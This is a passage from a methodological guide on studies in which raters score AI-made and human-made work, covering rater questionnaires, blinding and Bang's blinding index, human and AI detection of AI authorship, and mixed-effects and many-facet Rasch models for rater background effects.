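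None of these scales has questions about a particular kind of creative or professional work. Stein and colleagues left out specific uses so that studies in different fields could be compared. ATTARI-12 scores correlated at 0.60 with attitudes toward voice assistants and 0.68 with attitudes toward robots, which leaves more than half of the variation in each unexplained. General attitudes are also a limited guide to behaviour. In Luque-Reca, Penacoba and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence attitudes in higher education*, AIAS-4 scores only modestly predicted whether Spanish students adopted AI tools.

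Someone who welcomes AI that reads X-rays can still resent AI that writes novels, so a study of fiction should include at least one question about AI-written fiction, even if it also uses a general scale of attitudes toward AI.

### Credentials and familiarity with each work

Domain expertise includes both credentials and familiarity with the topic. A professor of management has the right credentials to judge a management paper but may know little about its topic. A study needs to ask raters about their credentials only once, but their familiarity can change with every work.

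Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked about both. They turned 120 published management articles into short research pitches, leaving out the methods and results. The raters were 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers, who sorted pitches into four levels of quality. None of the pitches presented AI-made research, but the questions would suit a study of AI work. For each pitch, raters answered four:

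- whether they had come across the idea or its source paper before;
- how good the idea was;
- how confident they were in that rating, from 1 to 5;
- how familiar they were with the topic, from 1 to 5.

Even the editors and board members rated their familiarity at only 3.15 on average, not far above the junior researchers' 2.81. Gong and colleagues checked whether each rating matched the prestige of the journal that had published the article. The senior group was right 36.2% of the time and the junior group 31.7%, compared with 25% for guessing.

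Familiarity barely predicted which of the senior group's ratings were right (a correlation of 0.013), and career stage didn't help either. Confidence was only slightly better, with correlations of 0.056 in the senior group and 0.095 in the junior group.

The study shows that researchers shouldn't assume confidence or familiarity with the subject makes someone a better rater. It is not strong evidence that expertise is worthless, though. Everyone on the panels worked in the field, so there were no outsiders to compare them with, and a journal's prestige is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality.

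Asking raters whether they have seen a work before is useful because a rater who recognises a story from a magazine knows that its author is human, even if the researchers have carefully hidden this, and may remember what critics thought of it. Asking how familiar raters are with a kind of work can show whether they are harsher on unfamiliar kinds, which matters if the AI works and the human works cover different topics.

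In Rondini's study, each rater had 120 drawings, so two more questions about each drawing would have meant 240 extra answers per rater. With that many works, it is better to ask only whether raters recognize any of them, and to do this after the scoring by showing all the works again on a few pages.

### When to ask

Asking raters about AI just before the rating task suggests that AI may have made some of the work, so they may start looking for signs of it. Asking afterwards avoids this, but the task may change their answers, as it may have done when people gave their opinions of AI art after the 50-picture test. The task is most likely to affect answers about attitudes, and won't change background facts such as whether someone has a degree in creative writing.

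Asking in a separate session, a few weeks before the rating, reduces both problems. The main risk is that the answers will be out of date, but attitudes toward AI seem fairly stable over a month. Stein and colleagues had 150 German students complete ATTARI-12 twice, about 31 days apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80. Correcting for measurement noise with the scale's alpha values raises the correlation to about 0.90. A major news story about AI between the sessions could make attitudes less stable.

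Adding a second session also reduces the number of raters with usable answers. Of the 166 students who completed the first questionnaire, 16 (about 10%) did not provide usable answers in both sessions, so researchers should recruit more raters than they need.

The gap between the two sessions helps little if raters connect them. The first questionnaire should have a neutral title and also ask about other subjects, such as reading habits and other software. The invitation to rate the work should not mention AI, and researchers can explain the connection after the study.

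In one study of 1,099 people, Tully and colleagues varied whether the knowledge test came before or after the questions about receptivity, and the order made no significant difference. This doesn't make these precautions unnecessary, because the participants were openly answering questions about AI in either order. The result suggests that a knowledge test has little effect on stated preferences, but the study didn't test its effect on raters who are supposed to be unaware that AI is involved.

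If there can be only one session, questions about training and work experience can come first, but any questions about AI should wait until the rater has finished scoring.

### A model questionnaire

This version is for a study of short stories. Raters answer questions 1 to 8 in the earlier session. They answer questions 9 and 10 after scoring all the stories, with each story shown again.

| Question | Answers | Reason for asking |
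|---|---|---|
| 1. In the past 30 days, how often did you use an AI tool such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini? | Never; once or twice; about once a week; most days; several times a day | Separates occasional users from heavy ones |
| 2. In the past 30 days, how often did you use AI to help you write or edit fiction? | Same as question 1 | General use may have little to do with use for this kind of work |
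| 3. Which AI tool do you use most for writing of any kind? | List of tools; other; none | The rater may recognise the style of the tool that wrote the stories |
| 4. A chatbot names a book to support its answer. What do you know about the book? | It exists; it may not exist; the chatbot has read it; don't know | Tests knowledge of AI errors (the second answer is right) |
| 5. You ask a chatbot the same question in two new conversations. What will happen? | The answers will be identical; they may differ; the second will always be better; don't know | Tests knowledge of how chatbots produce text (the second answer is right) |
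| 6. Overall, what is your opinion of AI? | 1 (very unfavourable) to 7 (very favourable) | Measures general attitude |
| 7. How do you feel about people publishing short stories written by AI? | 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive) | General attitude may not extend to fiction |
| 8. What training or paid work have you had in writing, editing or teaching fiction? | None; short course; degree; paid work, with number of years | Asks for facts, which researchers can check, instead of a claim to be an expert |
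| 9. Had you read any of this story before this study? | Yes; no; not sure | A rater who recognises the story may know who wrote it |
| 10. Before this study, how familiar were you with this kind of story? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) | A fiction expert may not know every genre |

Questions 4 and 5 are only a rough check, because a rater who picks at random among the first three answers has a one in nine chance of getting both right. A study in which AI knowledge matters should replace them with AICOS-S or GLAT. To compare its raters' attitudes with those in other research, a study should replace question 6 with one of the published scales.

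Question 8 suits a study of the stories' professional quality. For a study of how ordinary readers will receive them, it is more useful to ask how many short stories the rater read in the past year.

Researchers should also try the questions on a few people first and ask them to explain what each one means. Raters can misread a question that seems clear to the people who wrote it, as many of the Microsoft engineers may have done when asked about an author's level.

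## Hiding authorship and checking whether raters guessed it

Hiding who made each work (blinding) keeps labels from affecting the scores. But raters may still recognise AI work without a label, and some are much better at this than others. Even when a study hides authorship from every rater, half the panel could still know quite well which works AI made.

### Readers who recognise AI writing

The clearest evidence comes from a very small study. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, collected nonfiction articles from eight American publications, such as *National Geographic* and *The New York Times*. They had an AI model write its own version of each article from the title, subtitle, length and publication. Freelancers read 30 human and 30 AI articles in random order, judged whether a human or AI had written each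 one, and explained why. They got no training and weren't told which answers were right.

Nine people took part in the first experiment, which used GPT-4o. Five frequently used AI for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. The other four, called non-users below, either didn't use AI or used it only for things other than writing.

| | Frequent users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised as AI | 92.7% | 56.7% |
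| Human articles mistaken for AI | 4.0% | 51.7% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.39 | 4.03 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives false-alarm rates of 3.3% and 52.5%.)

The non-users guessed about as accurately as chance but were almost as confident as the frequent users. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The frequent users knew which words AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does, whereas the non-users believed the opposite.

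Nine people are too few to give a reliable figure for either group. But the way Russell and colleagues found the frequent users makes the difference somewhat more convincing. Only one of their first five recruits did well, and that person edited AI text every day. They then looked for four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well too. Even so, people who edit for a living may read more closely than others, whether or not they use AI.

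The five frequent users then judged another 240 articles, some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of all 300 articles, but some individuals did much worse. One mistook 30% of the human articles for AI in the Claude experiment. Another recognised 86.7% of GPT-4o's articles but only 16.7% of o1-pro's, and none after the researchers prompted o1-pro to disguise its style. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Raters who are excellent at spotting one model's writing can therefore still miss a newer model's.

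### Results from 2026

Newer studies mostly confirm that people in general are poor at recognising AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review of 30 studies, found accuracy clearly above chance in only 2 of 24 results for text, compared with 3 of 7 for images. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people texts in ten genres. AI had written half of the texts, and about 59% of the answers were correct. Accuracy depended on the genre, the model and some personal characteristics, but not on age.

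Several studies also link experience to accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants as a group couldn't distinguish AI news from human news, but those more familiar with fake news did better (a correlation of 0.35). *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* cites a study of journal editors, who generally had trouble recognising AI papers but did better if they had used language models. In Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people were 85.2% accurate overall, and those with more exposure to AI did better.

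Experience may also change the kind of mistake people make. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), analysts who rarely used AI mistook 40.5% of real images for AI, while daily users mistook 18.5%. Overall accuracy before training differed much less, at 68.4% for rare users and 72.4% for frequent or daily users, so rare users seem to have been more inclined to judge any image AI-generated, whether or not it was.

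It is uncertain how well frequent users would recognise text from the models of late 2026. The text still contains clues that a machine can detect, but people may not notice them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

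### Machine-learning specialists who could not tell

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't guarantee that a rater can recognize its writing. The 69 readers in *LLM or Human?* all had a background in statistics or computer science, and 71% reported a good or in-depth understanding of language models. They read abstracts (the summaries at the start of research papers) in three versions: the original, which dated from before ChatGPT's release, one that the model Llama 3.1 8B had edited, and one that it had written from the rest of the paper. The researchers told about half of the readers which version they were reading and asked the other 33 to guess.

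| True source | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Guessed human, edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Human | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Human, edited by AI | 4 | 11 | 18 |

Readers guessed the authorship correctly in only 35 of 98 cases (36%, against 33% by chance). They thought 61% of the fully AI-written abstracts were written by a person without help, but only 44% of the human ones. Their confidence averaged between 2.4 and 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4 and was highest for the fully AI-written abstracts, though they recognised only 3 of those 33.

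These readers may have done worse than Russell's frequent users because abstracts are short and follow a fixed pattern, or because telling AI-written text from AI-edited text is harder than telling AI text from human text. They may also have had less practice writing with AI. Asking raters what they know about AI is therefore a poor substitute for asking about their use of it in the kind of work being judged.

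The readers' guesses were related to their scores, which ran from −2 to 2:

| Believed author | Guesses | Clarity | Comprehensiveness | Engagement | Conciseness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 45 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| AI | 10 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Human, edited by AI | 43 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The paper interprets this as a preference for human authorship, but the evidence is thin. The significance tests compare each score with zero, not with the other scores, and readers answered "AI" only ten times. Abstracts they believed were written by AI scored slightly higher on clarity and trust than those they believed were written by humans. Abstracts they believed AI had edited scored lowest, yet the edited version received 55% of readers' choices when the researchers revealed the sources and asked for a favourite. The paper also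 notes that readers may have based their guesses about the author on the quality they perceived, rather than the other way round.

### How unequal blinding changes the gap

Suppose that AI and human works are equally good, and that every rater takes 0.8 points off any work they believe is AI-made. This is close to the label effect of 0.81 points in the poetry experiment. Suppose also that frequent users and non-users recognise AI work as often as Russell's readers did. Non-users then take 0.8 points off 56.7% of the AI works and 51.7% of the human works, so their AI–human gap is

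−0.8 × (0.567 − 0.517) = −0.04

For frequent users it is

−0.8 × (0.927 − 0.040) = −0.71

Nobody told either group who made the works. Frequent users and non-users are equally prejudiced, but the gap between ratings of AI and human work is almost 18 times as large among frequent users. Non-users instead show their prejudice by rating both kinds of work severely, taking an average of 0.45 points off AI work and 0.41 off human work.

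Frequent users may well be more tolerant of AI. If they take off only 0.2 points and non-users still take off 0.8, the results are as follows.

| | Gap with true labels | Gap with authorship hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Non-users | −0.80 | −0.04 |

Non-users would appear harsher on AI than frequent users if the works were labelled, but hiding authorship would reverse that order. Frequent users would then show the smaller gap only if their penalty were below about 0.045 points.

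These figures probably exaggerate the problem in a real study, since Russell's readers were looking for signs of AI, while raters who are judging quality may not be. Raters who are unsure who made a work may also lower their ratings less. At the 59% accuracy in Kalashnikova's study, which used equal numbers of AI and human texts, a penalty of 0.8 would produce a gap of only −0.14. Still, a difference between users and non-users in a blinded study doesn't show which group is more prejudiced.

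### Making the works harder to tell apart

The simplest precaution is to match the works on length, format and topic. In *LLM or Human?*, every version of an abstract summarised the same paper, the AI versions followed a guideline of 150 to 200 words, and one of the researchers corrected the AI's typesetting errors by hand. The works should also be matched on period. If all the human essays predate ChatGPT, raters can tell from a mention of the 2018 World Cup that a person wrote the essay.

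Formatting needs particular attention because it can reveal authorship. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 researchers and practitioners who worked with language models tried to tell AI texts from human ones in their native languages. Across nine languages, they were right 87.6% of the time on average. AI texts often had bullet points and the asterisks and hash signs of Markdown (a simple code for headings and bold type), while human texts were more often plain blocks with typos, hashtags or web links. AI texts also had fewer specific names, dates and figures, and varied less in length and structure.

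Removing these clues can also remove something that the study meant to judge.

| Change | What it may remove from the comparison |
|---|---|
| Set the same length for all works | One author's ability to be brief, or to be thorough |
| Convert everything to plain text | Headings and lists that help readers find information |
| Correct typos in the human work | A real difference in care |
| Prompt the AI to write less like AI | The quality of its ordinary output |
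| Have one AI model rewrite everything | Most differences in prose style |

Whether a study can safely remove features that reveal the author depends on what it measures. Bullet points can make a chatbot's instructions for fixing a tap more useful, so a study of usefulness should keep them, even if they reveal the author. A study of reasoning in essays can remove them with little loss. Si and colleagues could have an AI model rewrite all their research proposals because they wanted to compare the ideas, but doing this would ruin a comparison of prose styles.

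Prompting can make AI authorship harder to detect but doesn't fully hide it. Wang and colleagues' readers helped write prompts that asked for more specific details and less formulaic structure, and their average accuracy then fell to 72.5%. Paraphrasing alone did not disguise GPT-4o's articles from Russell's frequent users, whose majority vote was right about all 60 articles in that experiment.

Showing works in pairs keeps differences in rater severity from distorting the gap between ratings of AI and human work, but it may make the AI work easier to spot. Wang's readers were less accurate when they saw one text at a time, although those texts were also of different kinds from the paired ones. One reader was right 50.1% of the time on single Arabic tweets, while accuracy on pairs of Arabic news articles was over 90%. If a panel includes many frequent users of AI tools, it may be better to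 show works one at a time and give every rater a balanced mix of AI and human work.

Before recruiting raters, researchers can also show the works to an AI detector or a current language model and ask it to quote the passages that give away the author. This is a cheap way to find overlooked clues, such as an invented quotation or leftover formatting, but it can't establish whether human raters will be fooled.

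### Asking who made the work

Researchers should collect all the scores before asking about authorship, because people may not think about AI unless something prompts them to. In an experiment that Zhu and Molnar describe in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, participants read personal messages, such as an apology. Those who knew that AI had written a message thought less of the sender. Those who were told nothing about authorship judged the sender as favourably as those who believed a person had written the message.

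Asking raters about authorship after each work would make them suspicious before they reached the next one. In *LLM or Human?*, readers who had to guess the source often mentioned signs of authenticity when explaining which abstract they preferred, while those who knew the source wrote more about evidence and how well the abstract communicated. This suggests that guessing can distract raters from judging quality.

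After the scoring, the study can show the works again and ask:

"Who do you think made this work?" (A person; AI; cannot tell)

Raters who answer "cannot tell" can give their best guess on the next screen, and the others can explain what led them to their answer. A rater who mentions leftover Markdown has noticed a fault in the blinding, while one who mentions a dull plot may have guessed from the quality. If the study includes works that people and AI made together, the question also needs an answer option for those.

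Methodologists disagree about whether to offer "cannot tell" as an answer. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, recommend leaving it out because how often people choose it depends on how they understand the question. At two sites of the same medical trial, 29% and 72% of patients said they didn't know which treatment they had received. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials* mentions another worry, that people choose this answer to appear balanced. But leaving it out forces people who have no idea to make up an answer or skip the question.

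Asking for a best guess afterwards avoids most of this difficulty. In a trial of cholesterol drugs, researchers asked patients who had answered "don't know" to guess whether they had received the drug or the placebo. Of the 246 who guessed, 124 were right, almost exactly half, so as a group they didn't know which they had received.

Raters can become less accurate at guessing authorship when they are asked about many works. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy declined after about 30 texts, and participants increasingly answered "fake". If each rater scores more than about 30 works, researchers can ask raters to guess the authorship of only a random sample, with equal numbers of AI and human works.

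### Calculating Bang's blinding index

Bang's blinding index, which medical researchers introduced in 2004, measures how far the answers depart from an even split between right and wrong:

index = (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all answers

The index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of answers, including "cannot tell". It is 1 if everyone is right, −1 if everyone is wrong, and 0 if there are as many right answers as wrong ones. Researchers should calculate it separately for AI works and human works within each group of raters.

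*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) applies the index to a trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by AI or by sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. For the AI interpretations, the cardiologists guessed the source correctly 557 times and incorrectly 427 times, and said 756 times that they did not know. The index is (557 − 427) / 1,740, or 0.07. For the sonographers' interpretations, it is 0.09. Both values are close to 0, so the blinding worked well.

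Russell's readers could not answer "cannot tell", so their indices follow directly from the percentages.

| | AI articles | Human articles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Non-users | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

The average equals the difference in shares from the worked example, so multiplying it by the penalty gives the effect on the gap. With a penalty of 0.8, an average of 0.89 gives an effect of 0.71, and an average of 0.05 gives 0.04. This also works when some raters answer "cannot tell", provided those raters deduct about half the penalty.

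Averaging the index across the whole panel would hide the difference between the groups. A panel of 10 frequent users and 90 non-users would have an average index of about 0.13, which would suggest that blinding had worked, even though the frequent users would hardly be blinded.

The separate values for AI and human works can be misleading on their own if raters favour one answer. Petroff and colleagues give the example of an acupuncture trial. Among patients who had received real acupuncture, 33 guessed that it was real and 11 that it was fake. Among those who had received the fake treatment, 36 guessed real and 9 fake. Most patients in both groups believed the treatment was real, so their beliefs could hardly have created a difference between the groups. The average index of −0.05 reflects this, while the separate indices of 0.50 and −0.60 seem to show a serious failure of blinding. The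 separate values would be misleading in the same way for a panel that suspects every work of being AI-made.

Some researchers regard an index between −0.2 and 0.2 as successful blinding, and others accept −0.3 to 0.3. These limits are arbitrary. With a penalty of 0.8 points, an average index of 0.2 changes the gap by 0.16 points, which is harmless if the measured gap is 2 points but not if it is 0.2. The index also needs a confidence interval that accounts for each rater having answered many times, because four people who judge 60 articles each still provide evidence about only four people.

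A high index does not prove that raters' beliefs changed their scores. In a drug trial, researchers can ask patients what they think they received before the drug has had time to work, but raters must see the work before judging it, so they can always use its quality as a clue. If the AI stories in a study are bad, and raters expect AI stories to be bad, they will guess correctly even with every other clue removed.

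### Keeping the raters who guessed correctly

If the quality of the work influences raters' guesses about authorship, dropping those who guessed correctly can create a gap in ratings where none exists.

Suppose that half the AI works and half the human works deserve a 6, and the rest deserve a 4. Raters with no prejudice score every work correctly. When asked who made each work, they answer "human" for the 6s and "AI" for the 4s, so they guess correctly for the AI works that scored 4 and the human works that scored 6. Dropping those ratings leaves only AI works that scored 6 and human works that scored 4, which produces a gap of 2 points in favor of the AI works when the true gap is zero.

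The bias remains even if quality influences the guesses only slightly. If raters answer "human" for 60% of the 6s and 40% of the 4s, dropping the ratings with correct guesses leaves an average of 5.2 for AI works and 4.8 for human works, a false gap of 0.4 points in favour of AI. Keeping only the ratings with correct guesses would produce the same false gap in favour of human works.

Dropping raters who are good at guessing authorship overall would remove most of the frequent AI users. These raters may notice real weaknesses, such as clichés, that also reveal the author, so the remaining panel would be better blinded but might be worse at judging the work. The main result should therefore include everyone, with each group's scores and blinding indices reported beside it.

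### Why AI judges are no remedy

Having an AI model rate the work does not avoid these problems. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) compared the judgments of 556 people and 13 AI models. The test material came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. For each of 30 styles, the judges saw Queneau's version in English translation and one by GPT-4, and chose the better match for the style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

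| | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Change from true to swapped labels, in points | 13.7 | 34.3 |

The labels moved the AI judges two and a half times as far as they moved people, and every one of the 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. Queneau's name appeared on the human label, so his fame could have contributed. But the AI judges behaved in much the same way when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". (Haverals and Martin did not repeat this test with people.)

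The labels affected choices even when the exercise had a rule that anyone can check. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", which GPT-4's version used nine times. The AI judges chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 cases when it was labelled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it less often when it was labelled as human-written, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 when it was labelled correctly. These are small numbers from a single exercise, but they give little reason to think that AI judges apply rules more consistently than people.

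Removing the labels may have been enough for these judges, which dated from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are much better at telling whether a person or AI wrote the prose. In Desai and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Rewriting all the works in one style might not hide authorship from them either. When the prose came from AI and the ideas from a person, or the reverse, Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas at least 98% of the time.

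An AI judge may recognise the individual human author. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well. An unsigned story by a famous novelist could therefore still benefit from the novelist's reputation.

Desai and colleagues asked the models directly who had written each text, so their results don't show that a model marks down AI work when only asked to score it. Researchers who use an AI judge can check its blinding as they would a person's, by asking it about authorship in a separate conversation and calculating the same index. They can also give it the same works with true and swapped labels. This takes little effort and shows how much the judge would penalise work it recognised as AI-made.

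## Estimating and correcting for the influence of background

Raters still differ from one another when authorship is hidden, so researchers have to estimate how much the gap between ratings of AI and human work depends on who did the rating, and decide whether to adjust for it.

To illustrate the whole analysis, suppose a magazine is thinking of publishing AI-written stories, labelled as such. It asks 50 people to read the same 20 stories, ten by AI and ten by human writers, all truthfully labelled. Each person scores every story from 1 to 7 for style and for originality, and the magazine averages the two scores. Forty of the raters use AI for writing every week (users), and ten never do (non-users).

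| | Raters | Human stories | AI stories | AI–human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Non-users | 10 | 4.8 | 3.9 | −0.9 |
| Whole panel | 50 | 4.96 | 4.70 | −0.26 |

### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model is a regression that allows for the fact that many scores come from the same rater or concern the same work. For the magazine's data it looks like this:

score = 5.0 − 0.1 × AI − 0.2 × non-user − 0.8 × (AI × non-user) + rater + story + rater's own AI effect + noise

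"AI" is 1 for an AI story and 0 for a human one, and "non-user" is 1 for a non-user and 0 for a user.

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 5.0 | Users' mean score for human stories |
| AI | −0.1 | The gap among users |
| Non-user | −0.2 | How much lower non-users score human stories |
| AI × non-user | −0.8 | The gap among non-users minus the gap among users |

The second coefficient measures the effect of AI authorship only for the group coded 0, though it is easy to misread as the overall effect. If the magazine had coded users as 1 instead, the same data would give an AI coefficient of −0.9.

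The remaining terms vary from rater to rater or story to story. One captures how severe each rater is compared with others in the same group, and another captures how good each story is. The rater's own AI effect allows two non-users to have gaps of, say, −0.4 and −1.4. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the formula is:

```
score ~ ai * nonuser + (1 + ai | rater) + (1 | story)
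```

### Why controlling for background changes nothing

Researchers often control for raters' experience with AI by adding it to the model without its interaction with AI authorship. In the magazine's data, this gives an AI coefficient of −0.26, exactly the same as in a model that ignores background. Every rater scored equal numbers of AI and human stories, so there was no imbalance for the control to correct.

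Non-users score human stories 0.2 points lower than users do and AI stories 1.0 point lower, so the control gets a coefficient of −0.6, the average of the two. The groups nearly agree about the human stories and disagree sharply about the AI ones, but someone reading only this model would conclude that non-users are harsh markers and that AI stories do slightly worse.

Controlling for raters' background is useful when the assignment of raters to stories is unbalanced. If non-users had scored most of the AI stories, the control would remove the part of the false gap that comes from their severity. But the AI coefficient would still be a weighted average of the two groups' effects, −0.1 and −0.9.

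The same applies to any other trait. To compare users and non-users who have similar attitudes toward AI, the model must include an interaction between attitude and authorship. Adding attitude alone adjusts only for severity.

### Leaving out the rater's own AI effect

Suppose raters' true gaps vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. The difference of −0.8 then has a standard error of 0.24, so it is 3.4 standard errors from zero. If the magazine leaves out the rater's own AI effect, the standard error falls to about 0.16 and the result appears to be 4.9 standard errors from zero.

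This extra confidence is unwarranted. The ten AI scores from one non-user are mostly evidence about that person, but without that term the model treats them as ten nearly independent pieces of evidence about how non-users react to AI.

Heisig and Schaeffer (2019), in *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope for the Lower-Level Variable*, warn that omitting this slope usually makes results look much more certain than they are. When they added the slope in real applications, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error fell by 42% on average. About half of the comparable estimates published in the *European Sociological Review* between 2011 and 2016 came from models without the slope. A reader who sees a significant interaction between background and authorship should therefore first check whether the model included it.

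The term for stories matters because the magazine wants to know about AI stories in general, not only these ten. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) make the same point about experiments in which people respond to photographs of faces, where the conclusion should extend to other faces as well as other people.

If story quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each kind, the choice of stories alone gives the panel's gap a standard error of 0.22, however many raters there are. Variation among the 50 raters raises it to 0.24. The panel's gap of −0.26 is therefore compatible with no gap. The difference between users and non-users is much clearer, because both groups read the same stories and the choice of stories affects them equally.

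### The many-facet Rasch model

The mixed-effects model treats every step on the scale as the same size, which is a problem when scores cluster at one end. Most raters of the news summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed seldom used the low scores and gave many 7s.

When one group of raters is more lenient than another, the upper limit of the rating scale can create an apparent interaction, in which the groups seem to react differently to AI when they don't. For example, if raters only say whether a story is good, a lenient group might approve of 95% of human stories and 90% of AI stories, and a severe group of 70% and 53%. AI authorship roughly halves the odds of approval in both groups (from 19 to 9 in the lenient group, and from 2.3 to 1.1 in the severe one). The gap is only 5 percentage points in the lenient group, compared with 17 in the severe one, because the lenient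 group's approval rates are close to 100%.

The many-facet Rasch model works with odds. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted it in this form to ratings of 1,600 news summaries:

log[P(c+1) / P(c)] = quality − severity − dimension difficulty − threshold

This is the earlier equation in words, with "dimension" in place of "criterion" and with the same thresholds for every rater. All terms are in logits (logarithms of odds), so adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

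For example, if a story has quality 1.5, the rater has severity 0.5, the dimension has difficulty 0.3 and the threshold is 0.2, then the right side is 0.5. The odds are therefore 1.65, and the rater will choose the higher of the two scores 62% of the time. A rater one logit more severe would choose it 38% of the time.

Severity can differ a great deal even among trained raters. In *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009), Eckes analyses essays marked by 18 extensively trained examiners. Adjusted for the essays each had marked, their average scores ranged from 3.00 for the harshest examiner to 4.23 for the most lenient, on a four-level scale.

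The chapter cites a rule of thumb that the model needs at least 30 scores per rater and ten uses of each point on the scale. Each of the magazine's raters gives 40 scores (20 stories on two dimensions), which is enough to estimate severity but not to estimate separate thresholds for each rater. On a 7-point scale, ten uses of each point would take at least 70 scores. The magazine should therefore assume that all raters share the same thresholds.

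### Adding background by authorship

Like a regression without an interaction, the basic Rasch model assumes that a rater is equally severe on AI and human work. One more term removes this assumption:

log[P(c+1) / P(c)] = quality − severity − dimension difficulty − threshold + background × authorship

In the magazine's case, the new term is negative when a non-user scores an AI story and zero otherwise.

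Research on hate speech offers a good model for this. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) examined whether raters reacted more strongly to comments that targeted their own racial group. They used 50,000 social media comments that about 10,000 people had rated on ten aspects of hatefulness. A study of AI-produced work can use the same methods, replacing the rater's race with the rater's AI use and the group a comment targets with the work's authorship (human or AI).

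They estimated the interaction in three ways. First, they fitted the model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, then took the difference between each rater's two severity estimates. The median Black rater was 0.35 logits more sensitive to comments targeting Black people, which multiplies the odds of a more hateful rating by 1.42. For white raters the multiplier was 0.97, almost no difference.

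They then fitted a single model to both kinds of comment, with a separate interaction term for every rater. The results agreed fairly well with those of the first method (a correlation of 0.77), but most of the individual terms were indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because the average rater had scored only a few of these comments. They next used one term for each combination of rater group and target group, which improved the model's fit considerably. This last version is best for studying raters' backgrounds, while terms for individual raters are more useful for finding raters whose scores need a closer look.

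Sachdeva and colleagues call these differences "sensitivities" rather than "bias" because nobody knows the true hatefulness of a comment. The same caution applies to ratings of stories.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include each summary's source in their model, but they could not estimate that version, so they fitted a separate model for each source. When Sachdeva and colleagues fitted separate models, they held the difficulty values constant so that all the results would be on the same scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe no such step, which makes their corrected ranking harder to trust.

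Some of the change in ranking of the two models that ended up on top was unrelated to rater severity. One of them had already risen from third to second among the AI models in a version of the analysis that made no adjustment for raters. When two people rated the same summary, they agreed only poorly to moderately (weighted kappas of 0.31 to 0.50).

### Linking raters through shared works

All of the magazine's raters read the same stories. In a larger study, each rater may see only a fraction of the works, and the model can then compare two raters only if shared works connect them.

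Suppose raters 1 and 2 score one set of stories and raters 3 and 4 score another. If the first pair gives lower scores, they may be more severe or the stories they scored may be worse, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. If rater 2 also scores a few of rater 3's stories, all four raters are linked through shared stories, some of them only indirectly.

In a real example from the Council of Europe chapter, one examiner re-marked two essays from each of the other 17 examiners. Without this person's marks, the other 17 would have split into three groups whose severities could not be compared.

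DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that when most works can have only one rating, every rater also score the same small set of works. *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* reports that sparse designs can still reveal differential rater functioning, although some are much less sensitive to it than others.

In a study of raters' backgrounds, the shared set should contain both AI and human work, and both groups of raters should score all of it. If AI users and non-users share only human stories, the model can be used to compare their severity, but a difference in how they score AI stories could arise because one group happened to get better ones. Random assignment makes this unlikely only in a large study.

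### What the model cannot correct

A dislike of AI that every rater shares still looks just like lower quality, and the Rasch model cannot separate the two.

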